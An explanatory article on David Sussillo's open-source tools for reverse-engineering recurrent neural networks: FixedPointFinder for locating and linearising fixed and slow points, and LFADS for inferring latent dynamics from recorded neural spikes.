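# David Sussillo's open-source tools for analysing recurrent neural networks: FixedPointFinder and LFADS

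## What the tools are and the idea behind them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network with feedback connections. At each time step, it computes a new internal state from its previous state and the current input. The feedback gives it a memory, which makes it suited to sequential data. Neuroscientists also use RNNs as models of brain circuits. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs match the ones the experimenter wants. Because training does not specify how the network should produce those outputs, the trained network is a black box. It may perform its task almost perfectly even though nobody, including the person who trained it, can explain how.

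David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, and his collaborators have released several free software tools for analysing recurrent neural networks (RNNs). *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) introduced a toolbox that searches a trained network for the states where it comes to rest. *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) describes LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems), which fits an RNN to recordings of neurons. Both tools treat an RNN as a dynamical system, a system whose present state and input determine how it changes next. According to The Transmitter's profile *David Sussillo*, he is now a senior staff research scientist at Meta Reality Labs and an adjunct professor at Stanford, and previously worked at Google Brain.

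### States, fixed points and eigenvalues

The state of an RNN is the list of numbers it carries from one time step to the next. In simple designs there is one number per unit (a unit is an artificial neuron), so a network of 100 units has a state of 100 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The point moves as the network runs, and the update function F determines where it goes. In discrete time, F takes the present state and input and returns the next state. In continuous time, F returns the state's velocity. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), analysed continuous-time networks of this form:

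dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Wᵢₖ tanh(xₖ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ

Left alone, each xᵢ decays towards zero. The other units push it up or down through the connection weights W, and the inputs u through the weights B. The function tanh squashes each unit's activity to between −1 and 1. Only tanh makes the system hard to solve, because without it the system would be linear and textbook algebra would be enough.

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Fixed points are useful because a nonlinear system behaves almost linearly near them. Pollock (2020), in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, shows this with a single number x whose velocity is sin x. The velocity is zero at every multiple of π. Near x = π the sine curve slopes downwards, so a small push to the right produces a leftward velocity and x returns. Near x = 0 the curve slopes upwards, so a small push grows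 exponentially at first. Far from 0 the linear approximation fails, and x ends up at π or −π.

With many dimensions, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. In continuous time, its entry in row i and column j measures how much the velocity of xᵢ changes when xⱼ changes slightly. Linearisation means replacing the network near a fixed point with the linear system that the Jacobian defines. In that system, a small disturbance along certain directions, called eigenvectors, only grows or shrinks, and each direction's eigenvalue gives the rate. When eigenvalues come in complex pairs, the disturbance rotates, and in continuous time the imaginary part sets the speed of rotation.

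Whether a fixed point is stable depends on all its eigenvalues, and the test differs with the kind of time:

- In continuous time, a disturbance dies away if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.
- In discrete time, it dies away if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, because each step multiplies the disturbance by the eigenvalue.

A fixed point that passes the test is an attractor, which draws in all nearby states. A saddle attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others.

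### Searching for places where the network stops

Running the network with a constant input is enough to find an attractor, because the state eventually settles unless it falls into a cycle or into chaos. Running the equations backwards turns growth into decay, so it finds repellers, which push states away in every direction. Neither method finds a saddle, because the state escapes along the unstable directions when run forwards and along the stable ones when run backwards. A state run forwards would reach the saddle only if it lay exactly on the stable directions, and rounding errors alone are enough to knock it off.

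This is a serious gap, because saddles are important to how trained networks compute. States from a large region can move towards a saddle with one unstable direction, then go to one of two attractors depending on which side of the saddle they fall. This is roughly what a network needs to choose between two outcomes.

Sussillo and Barak got round the difficulty by searching for low speed directly. They defined

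q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where F is the velocity, so q is half the squared speed. (For a discrete-time network, the change over one step, F(x) − x, takes the place of the velocity.) Since q is a sum of squares, it is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. An optimiser starts at some state and moves downhill on q until it can go no lower. The path it takes is not one the network itself would follow, and for that reason it can reach a saddle. Around a typical saddle q forms a bowl, because a step in any direction, stable or unstable, makes the network move faster.

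The function q usually has many local minima, and each run of the optimiser finds one of them. Sussillo and Barak therefore ran each network on its task, recorded the states it passed through, and started the optimiser from a random selection of those states. This concentrates the search on the region the network uses, but it doesn't guarantee finding every fixed point. They then computed the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each point they found.

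### An example in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a system small enough to solve by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

At a fixed point both velocities are zero. The second equation then gives x₂ = x₁/2, and the first gives either x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1, so the three fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Differentiating each velocity with respect to each variable gives the Jacobian, with rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1).

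At the origin, the rows become (0, 1) and (½, −1). The eigenvalues λ solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, so they are (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.37 and −1.37. One is positive and the other is negative, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points, the rows are (−1, 0) and (½, −1) and both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

Now start at (0.2, 0). If one simply runs the system, x₂ rises above zero, x₁ climbs after it, and the state ends at the attractor (1, ½). If one instead goes downhill on

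q = ½[(1 − x₁²)²x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²]

from the same starting place, the descent ends at the saddle. Other starting places lead the optimiser to one of the attractors, which is why the method needs many of them.

Suppose a program simulates the same system in discrete steps of 0.1 time units, adding 0.1 times the velocity at each step. Every eigenvalue λ of the continuous system becomes 1 + 0.1λ, so the origin's eigenvalues become about 1.04 and 0.86, and both eigenvalues at each attractor become 0.9. Under the discrete rule, the origin is still a saddle and the attractors are still stable. But applying the discrete rule to the origin's original eigenvalues, 0.37 and −1.37, would swap the saddle's stable and unstable directions.

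Nobody can check the answer by hand in a trained network, so the test is whether the linear approximation around its fixed points predicts what the network does. Besides a three-bit memory, which later became the standard demonstration of FixedPointFinder, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying which. Each input gave the network a different fixed point in the middle of the corresponding oscillation, which disappeared without the input. All 51 fixed points had exactly two unstable dimensions, with a complex pair of eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. This is fairly strong evidence, because the oscillations ran a long way from the fixed points, where a linear approximation might not have held. Sussillo and Barak checked this and found that the linear term was at least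 twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 trajectories.

### Slow points

A descent on q can also end somewhere q is small but not zero. A slow point is a state that changes so little per step that it acts like a fixed point over the length of the task. Sussillo and Barak's second two-dimensional system shows how one can arise:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is negative, there are two fixed points, a saddle and an attractor. They merge when a reaches zero, and there are none when a is positive. Yet q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the speed is a/√2, and trajectories still funnel through the area. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2. (The paper gives the second as −√2, which is an error.) States near this "ghost" of a fixed point therefore move quickly towards a line and then slowly along it.

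A linear approximation around a slow point is valid only for disturbances of intermediate size. The linear term must be larger than the quadratic term, which rules out large disturbances, and larger than the remaining velocity at the point itself, which rules out very small ones. The approximation therefore holds in a ring-shaped region around the slow point. At a true fixed point the velocity is zero, so the region extends all the way to the point.

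We should expect trained networks to have slow points because training rewards the right output only during the trial. If trials last half a minute, a memory that fades over an hour works as well as a permanent one. A noisy network would also behave in much the same way at a very slow point as at a fixed one.

Sussillo and Barak found a clear case in a network of 100 units that they trained to compute a moving average. Pulses with values between −1 and 1 arrived at random intervals of 5 to 30 seconds, and after each one the network had to output the average of the last two. This requires remembering two numbers, which an engineer might do by building in a plane of attracting fixed points, with one dimension for each number. The trained network approximated such a plane with a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At every point on the sheet, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other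 98 directions decayed fast, so a disturbed state quickly returned to the sheet and then stayed nearly where it landed. Simulations lasting 1,000 seconds revealed a slow drift along the sheet, organised by two points with q around 10⁻²¹. Sussillo and Barak call these fixed points but acknowledge that they may be ghosts.

How slow the state must be depends on the task. Its speed is √(2q), so at q = 10⁻⁷ it would move about 0.013 in 30 seconds, which hardly matters here. At q = 10⁻⁴, the loosest cut-off in the paper, it would move about 0.4 in the same time if its speed stayed constant.

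As a further test, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the one belonging to the nearest of 2,000 slow points. This substitute stored a new pulse well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067 against the real network, but it was worse at moving the previous pulse into the older memory slot, where the error was 0.074. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses that range from −1 to 1, so the linear approximation of the second operation is only rough. Using the nearest point is also only one possible rule, and Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) list the choice of which fixed point to expand around among the significant challenges of the approach. The 2013 tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional problems.

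### The software and who wrote it

The 2013 analyses relied on derivative formulas worked out in advance for one type of network, so anyone with a different design had to derive new ones. FixedPointFinder avoids this by using automatic differentiation, which computes the derivatives of whatever network the user supplies. Golub and Sussillo wrote it for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and it now also has a version for PyTorch, another such library.

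LFADS also has a TensorFlow implementation, which can be used from Matlab. O'Shea's *LFADS Run Manager for Matlab Documentation* describes Matlab tools that organise datasets, launch training runs and load the results, while the TensorFlow code does the fitting. Google Research's *Computation Through Dynamics* (2019) is a set of teaching notebooks, mostly in JAX, a Google library for fast numerical computing. One notebook finds the fixed points of a network trained to classify whether the sum of a noisy input is above or below zero, and another explains a version of LFADS written for readability. A related package, Maheswaranathan and Ramasesh's *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks (RENN)*, trains common types of RNN and analyses their approximate fixed points.

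| Software | Purpose | Authors | Year | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixedPointFinder | Finds fixed points of a trained RNN and linearises around them | Golub and Sussillo | 2018 | TensorFlow, later also PyTorch |
| LFADS | Infers the dynamics behind recorded neural spikes | Sussillo and Abbott (approach), with Pandarinath, Collins and Jozefowicz | 2017 (code), 2018 (article) | TensorFlow |
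| LFADS Run Manager | Sets up and manages LFADS runs | O'Shea, with contributors | 2017 | Matlab, calling TensorFlow |
| Computation Through Dynamics | Tutorials on fixed points, LFADS and training | Google Research (no individual authors in the README) | 2019 | JAX |
| RENN | Trains RNNs and analyses their fixed points | Maheswaranathan and Ramasesh | 2020 | JAX |

"Sussillo's tools" is a loose label. Golub wrote nearly all of FixedPointFinder, and 234 of the 246 commits (saved changes to the code) in his and Sussillo's repository came from his account. Commits are a crude measure, though, and miss Sussillo's main contribution, the underlying method. Sussillo contributed more directly to LFADS. According to the contribution statement in Pandarinath and colleagues' paper, he and Larry Abbott, his former doctoral supervisor at Columbia, developed the algorithmic approach, with contributions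 from Chethan Pandarinath, Jasmine Collins and Rafal Jozefowicz. Daniel O'Shea wrote the Run Manager, with contributions from Pandarinath, Sussillo and Reza Keshtkaran. Sussillo's GitHub profile lists the notebooks as his current work, but doesn't establish who wrote which. The label fits RENN least well, since Sussillo is not listed as an author or among its main committers, but RENN's documentation puts his 2013 paper with Barak first among the examples of what the package is for.

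## Finding fixed points with FixedPointFinder

FixedPointFinder's automatic differentiation helps most with gated networks, in which learned switches called gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The two popular kinds are the LSTM (long short-term memory) network and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Their derivatives are laborious to work out by hand. One can instead estimate them by slightly changing each number in the state and rerunning the network, but Golub and Sussillo point out that this usually takes too much computation for all but the smallest models.

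FixedPointFinder computes the gradient of q and the Jacobian automatically, so the same few lines of code can analyse a plain RNN, an LSTM, a GRU or a custom architecture.

### Running a search

The user first supplies the network as a function that takes an input and a state and returns the next state. Any function will do if it performs exactly one time step, the software library can differentiate it, and it processes many states at once, one per row, without mixing the rows. The easiest mistake is to leave out part of the state. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers, a hidden state and a cell state, and a point is fixed only if neither changes. A 16-unit LSTM therefore has a state of 32 numbers, and Golub and Sussillo require starting values for both lists.

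The user then chooses a constant input, either one for the whole search or one for each starting state. The points found exist only for that input, so the choice should match the research question. For memory tasks with brief pulses, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero because they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained networks to add up one of two noisy signals, with a constant cue specifying which. They held the cue at its value for the trial and set both noisy signals to zero. Setting the cue to zero as well would have described a condition that never occurs in the task.

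Starting states should come from the region the network visits during its task. Pollock warns that the search easily finds fixed points far outside that region that are irrelevant to the task. He suggests a grid of starting states across the region, but this is impractical in 100 dimensions, so researchers usually sample visited states instead. The sample should include states from every task condition, because a search that starts only from easy trials may miss fixed points that matter in hard ones.

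The optimiser now moves each starting state downhill on q, and the settings determine when it stops. Two later packages with their own versions of the search, rnntoolkit and canns, have these defaults:

| Setting | rnntoolkit | canns |
|---|---|---|
| Target for q | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Smallest improvement in q that counts | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Maximum number of steps | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Initial learning rate (step size) | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
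| Distance below which two points count as one | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Drop points far from the starting states | yes | yes |
| Search again from points with high q | no | no |
| Final limit on q | none | 10⁻⁸ |

At q = 10⁻¹², the state moves about 1.4 millionths of a unit per step, or 0.0014 in 1,000 steps, which is negligible for most tasks. But rnntoolkit also stops when q is barely improving (it multiplies the tolerance by the current learning rate) or when it runs out of steps. In either case, it can return points whose q is still large. Running out of steps is a real possibility because the package uses Adam, a standard optimiser that moves each number in the state by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 5,000 steps shift each number by about 0.5, so a search that starts further away than that will not reach the fixed point in time.

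Users must therefore check the final q of every point and discard those that are too fast. BrainPy, a related package, has a separate step for this, and RENN returns each point's squared speed so that users can filter the points themselves. There is no universal threshold. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for modelling neural recordings, used 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex.

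Many starting states lead to the same fixed point, so the software merges points that lie very close together. canns keeps the copy with the lowest q. Merging works well for isolated points, but on a continuous line or sheet of slow points, the final count is not meaningful in itself because it depends on the merging distance and the number of starting states. The software also drops points that end up far from all the starting states.

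Next come the Jacobians and their eigenvalues. It helps to convert an eigenvalue λ into a time constant, the number of steps in which a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size:

time constant = −1 / ln|λ|

An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a decay time constant of about 100 steps, and 0.9 gives about 9.5. Whether 0.99 is slow enough to act as memory depends on the length of a trial, because 78% of a disturbance remains after 25 steps but less than 1% remains after 500.

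Eigenvalues have two limitations. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a network near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, but only if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1 (in discrete time). A perfect memory has such an eigenvalue. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap but report that it hasn't caused major problems in practice. Eigenvalues also describe only what eventually happens to a disturbance, which may grow before it dies away. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports an example in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images. Every eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value, yet a single step could amplify disturbances in some directions.

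The last step is to plot the fixed points together with some of the network's trajectories. The usual axes are the first three principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. Points that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

### The three-bit memory

The standard demonstration is the 3-bit flip-flop task. The network has three input channels, each with a matching output. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1, and its output must hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two channels. Since each output can take two values, the network must be able to remember eight combinations.

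Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task. They ran it through every possible transition between memories and started the search from 600 of the states it passed through. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and served no obvious purpose.

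The eight memories are like the corners of a cube, where changing one bit means moving along an edge. A cube has 12 edges, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Networks that engineers design to store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

To test whether the saddles played a role in switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of the pulse for one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), in small increments from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory. Once the pulse was large enough, the state passed the saddle and settled into the new memory. The states that would flow exactly into the saddle form a boundary between the two memories, and a pulse flips the bit only if it pushes the state across that boundary.

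This experiment is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone because it involved intervening in the network, but it covers only one of the 24 one-bit transitions. Plotting the three principal components would have hidden part of the effect, since the pulses moved the state in other dimensions, so Sussillo and Barak used the input direction as one of the axes.

Golub and Sussillo repeated the task with a 16-unit LSTM as the worked example for their toolbox. They again found eight attractors, one per memory, with saddles that govern the transitions. The two networks differed greatly in size and design, so the similarity suggests that the task strongly influences the solution.

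### Testing an explanation

A trained network may have fixed points that play no part in its behaviour. Pollock therefore advises users to decide what kind of fixed points could produce the behaviour before searching for them. Without a hypothesis, users can easily invent a role for any fixed point they find.

An untrained network of the same design is a useful control. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* found that every fixed point was an attractor in both the trained Continuous Thought Machine and an untrained one. The architecture produced attractors even without training, so their presence alone cannot explain what the network learned.

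Another test is to predict the network's next state using the linear approximation around the nearest fixed point. Smith and colleagues did this on trials not used for training, but they had to restart from the true state at every step because the linear predictions diverged without these restarts. Predicting one step ahead is easy when the network's state changes slowly, since even a forecast of no change would do well. The error is more informative when compared with the error of that forecast.

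One can also damage the network and see whether the structure survives. Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights of their moving-average network, which stored its memory on a sheet of slow points. At a noise level of 0.006, the points became faster, but the sheet stayed in about the same place and the network still worked, with some drift, so the explanation didn't depend on finely tuned weights.

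### Where the search fails

The most deceptive failure is a local minimum of q that isn't a fixed point. In discrete time, the slope of q can be zero at a moving state only if the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which a perfect memory also has. For example, the two-dimensional "ghost" from the previous section, with a = 0.3, has continuous-time eigenvalues of 0 and −2, which become 1 and 0.8 when it is simulated in steps of 0.1 time units. The state moves 0.021 per step in the direction with eigenvalue 1, but someone who looked only at the eigenvalues would conclude that the system can store a value along that direction indefinitely.

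Here q is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, so filtering would remove the point. With a = 10⁻⁵, q would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and filtering would keep the point, but the state would move less than a millionth of a unit per step.

Missed fixed points are harder to detect because the search doesn't show how many remain. Repeating it with more starting states can reveal missed points, but finding no new ones doesn't prove that the list is complete.

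Some networks compute with limit cycles, which are closed loops that the state goes round indefinitely, rather than with fixed points. The state may never slow down on a limit cycle, so a search for low speed can miss it. Fixed points were still useful for analysing the 2013 sine-wave network, because each of its oscillations went round a fixed point whose eigenvalues gave the frequency. But the four slowest oscillations had a second fixed point outside the loop, and Sussillo and Barak had to decide which one to analyse.

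Changing inputs cause a different problem because they move the fixed points. In the Continuous Thought Machine, the conditions that determine the fixed point change at every step. The state trailed the moving point by one step, and the gap almost exactly matched the point's latest move in size and direction. The fixed point was still informative, but as a target that the state had not yet reached. In a network that settles more slowly, the state might never get near the fixed point.

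Fixed points also don't show the full shape of the boundaries between regions that lead to different attractors. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) proposes training a separate neural network to compute a function of the state that is zero exactly on such a boundary. A researcher can then calculate the smallest push that would move the state across the boundary, instead of trying pulses of many sizes. The method worked on trained RNNs with 64 dimensions.

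### Other ways to search

*Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) replaces the descent on q with a walk along a curve. The states whose velocity is parallel to a chosen direction normally form a curve, called a directional fibre. It contains every fixed point, because a velocity of zero counts as parallel to any direction. For tanh networks with an invertible weight matrix, Katz and Reggia proved how long each step can be without losing the curve. The walk can still miss fixed points, because the curve may consist of separate pieces and a walk covers only one.

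In one 64-unit network, the walk found 694 fixed points that a conventional solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the walk missed. The solver, like FixedPointFinder, could also end at slow points. These counts don't show how many of the missed points would matter for a task, but they are a good reason not to assume either list is complete. Katz and Reggia also offer a less arbitrary filter than a threshold on q. They reject a point if its computed velocity is larger than rounding errors could explain.

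Every fixed point can be listed for some networks with piecewise-linear units, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. N of these units divide the state space into up to 2ᴺ regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each one. Algebra gives a candidate for each region, which is a fixed point of the network only if it lies inside that region. With 100 units there can be about 10³⁰ regions, far too many to check.

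Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, proved that far fewer regions matter if the network has low rank, meaning its recurrent weights confine the dynamics to a few dimensions. With 100 ReLU units and rank 2, the state can reach at most 5,051 regions, and solving each one is guaranteed to find every fixed point. One of their rank-2 networks had 17 fixed points, and an approximate search for piecewise-linear networks generally missed some of them when given the same amount of computation. The exact method requires too much computation as the rank rises, and it doesn't apply to tanh networks, standard LSTMs or GRUs. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the approximate search to continuous time and adds a way to detect limit cycles.

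Smith and colleagues avoid a separate search for fixed points by training the RNN together with a switching linear system, which approximates the RNN by moving from one linearisation to another. A small extra network, trained at the same time, chooses the point to linearise around for each state. The training penalises both points that the RNN would move away from and differences between the RNN and its linear approximation. The linear system can then run for a whole trial without diverging. No theorem guarantees a good approximation, so the user still has to check it.

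The method can also change the network it is meant to explain. On the 3-bit memory task, an ordinary GRU had attractors with saddles between them, but the jointly trained GRU used eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the ordinary GRU's trained weights. On the task with two noisy signals, however, joint training left the solution much the same. Explaining an existing network still requires searching that network for fixed points.

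## Inferring dynamics from recordings with LFADS

FixedPointFinder needs a network whose update rule the user can run and differentiate. Neuroscientists have no such rule for a patch of cortex, only recordings of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, from perhaps one or two hundred of its neurons. LFADS trains an RNN, the generator, to reproduce such a recording. The generator's equations are known, and neuroscientists hope that its activity follows the same dynamics as the brain area.

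The main difficulty is noise. A neuron that fires 20 times per second produces on average 0.1 spikes in 5 milliseconds, so about nine in ten such windows contain no spikes even when its rate is steady. Researchers traditionally average over many repetitions of the same movement, which discards the differences between them. LFADS instead estimates each neuron's firing rate on each trial, on the assumption that one dynamical system with relatively few dimensions drives all the neurons.

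### From spikes to rates and back

Sussillo, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, built the model as a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses the data into a short random code while the other reconstructs the data from that code. In LFADS the code is the generator's initial state and, optionally, an input at each time step. If xₜ is the list of spike counts in time bin t, the model processes a trial as follows:

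1. **Encoder.** Two RNNs read the spike counts, one forwards and one backwards. Their final states determine a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the generator's initial state g₀, and the program draws g₀ from that normal distribution.
2. **Controller.** Another RNN computes cₜ = RNN(cₜ₋₁, eₜ, fₜ₋₁), where eₜ comes from a second pair of encoders and fₜ₋₁ is the generator's latest output. The state cₜ sets the mean and standard deviation of the inferred input uₜ, which the program also draws at random.
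3. **Generator.** gₜ = RNN(gₜ₋₁, uₜ)
4. **Factors.** fₜ = W_fac gₜ, a short list of numbers that summarises the generator's activity.
5. **Rates.** rₜ = exp(W_rate fₜ), with one rate per neuron. The exponential keeps the rates positive.
6. **Spikes.** xₜ ~ Poisson(rₜ), so each count is a random draw whose average is the rate.

All the RNNs are GRUs. The generator's weights are the same on every trial, so g₀ and the inputs must account for every difference between trials apart from the Poisson noise. Users who believe the recorded area ran without outside influence can leave out the controller, and g₀ alone must then account for these differences.

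Training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log Poisson(xₜ | rₜ) + D[Q(g₀) ‖ P(g₀)] + Σₜ D[Q(uₜ) ‖ P(uₜ)]

The first term measures the fit to the spikes. For one neuron in one bin, with rate r and spike count x, it equals r − x log r plus a constant, and is lowest when r equals x. The other terms penalise the code. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution Q for this trial is from a prior P that doesn't depend on the trial's data.

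For g₀, Pandarinath and colleagues used a prior with mean 0 and variance 0.1, so each number in g₀ adds

D = ½[(σ² + μ²)/0.1 − 1 − ln(σ²/0.1)]

If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ² = 0.1 on every trial, the penalty is zero, but g₀ contains no information about the trial. A mean of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 1.15 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if the fit improves by more than that. A further penalty on the size of the recurrent weights favours simple dynamics. Pandarinath and colleagues raised both penalties gradually over the first 2,000 training steps, because a full KL penalty at the start can cause the optimiser to settle on a g₀ that contains no information about the trial.

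### Tests on simulated and real neurons

Sussillo and colleagues first tested LFADS on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. They simulated 30 neurons whose rates depended on random mixtures of the three variables, with a baseline of only 5 spikes per second. There were 65 starting points and 20 one-second trials from each, of which they kept four for testing. The table gives R², the share of each variable's variance that a method recovered:

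| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLGP (smooth latent variables, nonlinear readout) | 0.477 | 0.377 | 0.015 |
| GPFA (smooth latent variables) | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| PfLDS (linear dynamics, nonlinear readout) | 0.784 | 0.732 | 0.368 |
| LFADS | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.821 |

LFADS did best on all three variables, and by a wide margin on the third. Sussillo and colleagues deliberately made the problem harder than in an earlier test of vLGP by using fewer neurons, lower firing rates and faster dynamics, so the gap may be smaller on easier data.

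Pandarinath and colleagues applied LFADS to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey's motor and premotor cortex. The monkey made 2,296 straight or curved reaches of 108 types, and the model received no information about the movements. A linear decoder predicted hand velocity from the firing rates LFADS inferred with an average R² of 0.90, compared with 0.69 for GPFA and 0.66 for smoothed spikes. LFADS did better with 25 neurons for horizontal velocity, or 50 for vertical, than the other methods did with all 202.

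Good decoding shows that the rates are informative, but it is weak evidence about the generator's dynamics. Pandarinath and colleagues tested the dynamics more directly, using 19 groups of reach directions. For each group, they trained a generator on the other 18, froze it, and then trained only the encoder on the omitted reaches. The frozen generator still produced rotating activity in the same plane as before. It had therefore learned something general about reaching, although rotation in a plane is a coarse feature that many different systems share.

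A single LFADS model also combined 44 sessions recorded over 162 days with a 24-channel probe, which picked up different neurons each time. Each session had its own matrices for converting spikes to the model's inputs and factors to rates, while all sessions shared one generator. The combined model's R² for hand velocity was on average 0.22 higher than that of models trained on single sessions.

In a test of the controller, a cursor jumped left or right during a quarter of the reaches. The inferred inputs differed between upward and downward targets soon after the target appeared, and between left, right and no jump around the time of the jump. The exact timing of these inputs is less informative, because the encoders read the whole trial in both directions, so an inferred input can precede its cause.

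### Running LFADS on an integrator

The JAX notebooks from Google Research demonstrate LFADS on a simulated integrator, an RNN trained to output the running total of its input. The input is white noise, which is random and independent from one step to the next. The notebooks turn the RNN's activity into spikes and give LFADS only those spikes, from which it has to recover both the RNN's hidden states and its input.

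An ideal integrator adds each input uₜ to a running total sₜ: sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + uₜ. Nothing in the past predicts uₜ, so an initial state alone cannot explain a trial, and the controller has to supply the inputs. The input is also harder to recover than the running total, because it is the difference between two successive totals and the errors in estimating them can easily be larger than that difference.

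Pandarinath and colleagues ran a similar example in which the RNN integrated until it reached +1 or −1. They generated 800 noise sequences and five sets of spikes from each, giving 4,000 one-second trials. An analysis like this has the following stages.

The user counts spikes in short time bins, and each bin becomes one time step of the RNNs. Pandarinath and colleagues used bins of 5 or 10 milliseconds for motor cortex recordings. LFADS cannot represent changes that happen within a single bin.

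**Sizes and penalties.** The user sets the number of generator units, factors and inferred inputs. The integrator needs one input because the true input is a single number. For the cursor-jump recordings, Pandarinath and colleagues allowed four inputs: two for oscillations in the two recorded areas, one for the target and one for the jump. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* describes a version of LFADS for calcium imaging, with 256 generator units, 32 factors and one input. Penalties vary much more between datasets than these sizes do. In the calcium imaging study, the weight penalty was 10⁻⁹ for one cell type and 10⁻³ for the other.

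Pandarinath and colleagues trained LFADS on 80% of the trials and used the rest to monitor the fit. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by 5% whenever the training error stopped improving, at most once every six passes through the data. Training ended when the rate reached 10⁻⁵, which takes at least about 800 passes. They kept the version with the lowest error on the held-out trials.

Because the code is random, two runs on the same trial give different rates. Users therefore draw many codes for each trial and average the results. Pandarinath and colleagues used 1,024 draws for the integrator's input.

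In the integrator example, the user can now compare the inferred states and input with the true ones. The inferred states may be a rotated or stretched version of the real ones, and the inferred input may have the wrong sign or scale, because the model's weights can compensate. The user therefore fits a linear map between the inferred and true values before computing R². With real neurons, the true values are unknown, but the user can still look for obvious mismatches. *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics*, a study of the mouse cerebellum, checked every inferred rate against the raw spikes and the trial averages.

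### Copying the spikes

The fit to the spikes is best when each rate equals the spike count, but a model that achieved this would only be copying its input. Sussillo and colleagues describe the result as "spiky" rates, with fast changes that don't generalise to held-out data, especially near the start of a trial or just after a strong input.

Holding back neurons exposes copying more reliably than holding back trials. The encoder must read a held-out trial's spikes to process it, so the model can copy those spikes too. When neurons are held back, the model has to predict their activity from the other neurons. The score, in bits per spike, measures how much better these predictions are than using each neuron's average rate.

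In 2019, Mohammad Reza Keshtkaran and Pandarinath introduced coordinated dropout to keep the model from copying its input. At each training step, the method removes a random part of the input counts and trains the model only on its predictions for the removed part. Because the model can't copy counts it doesn't receive, it has to predict them from other neurons and other times.

This also makes automatic tuning practical, since a search for the lowest validation error would otherwise favour models that copy their input. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes the procedure, AutoLFADS, which trains many models in parallel, periodically ranks them on validation data, and replaces the worst with copies of the best with slightly altered settings. AutoLFADS still ranks models by how well they reconstruct the data, and a model with the wrong dynamics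 can reconstruct the data well.

### Input or internal dynamics?

A change in neural activity may come from the recorded area's own dynamics or from an unmeasured input, and researchers often cannot tell which from the spikes alone. If LFADS inferred as many inputs as there are neurons, its controller could produce the whole recording through those inputs, and its generator would need no dynamics. Pandarinath and colleagues therefore advise using as few inputs as possible.

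Sussillo and colleagues showed how the confusion arises by sending one brief pulse per trial into a chaotic RNN of 50 units. In most trials the inferred input peaked near the time of the real pulse. But when they made the RNN more strongly chaotic, LFADS also used the inferred input at other times, to account for activity that the RNN had generated by itself. As a control, they took RNNs that had received no pulses and fitted models that allowed for an input. The inferred input was about as weak as in the pulse-free parts of the other trials, so a clear peak is at least some evidence of a real input.

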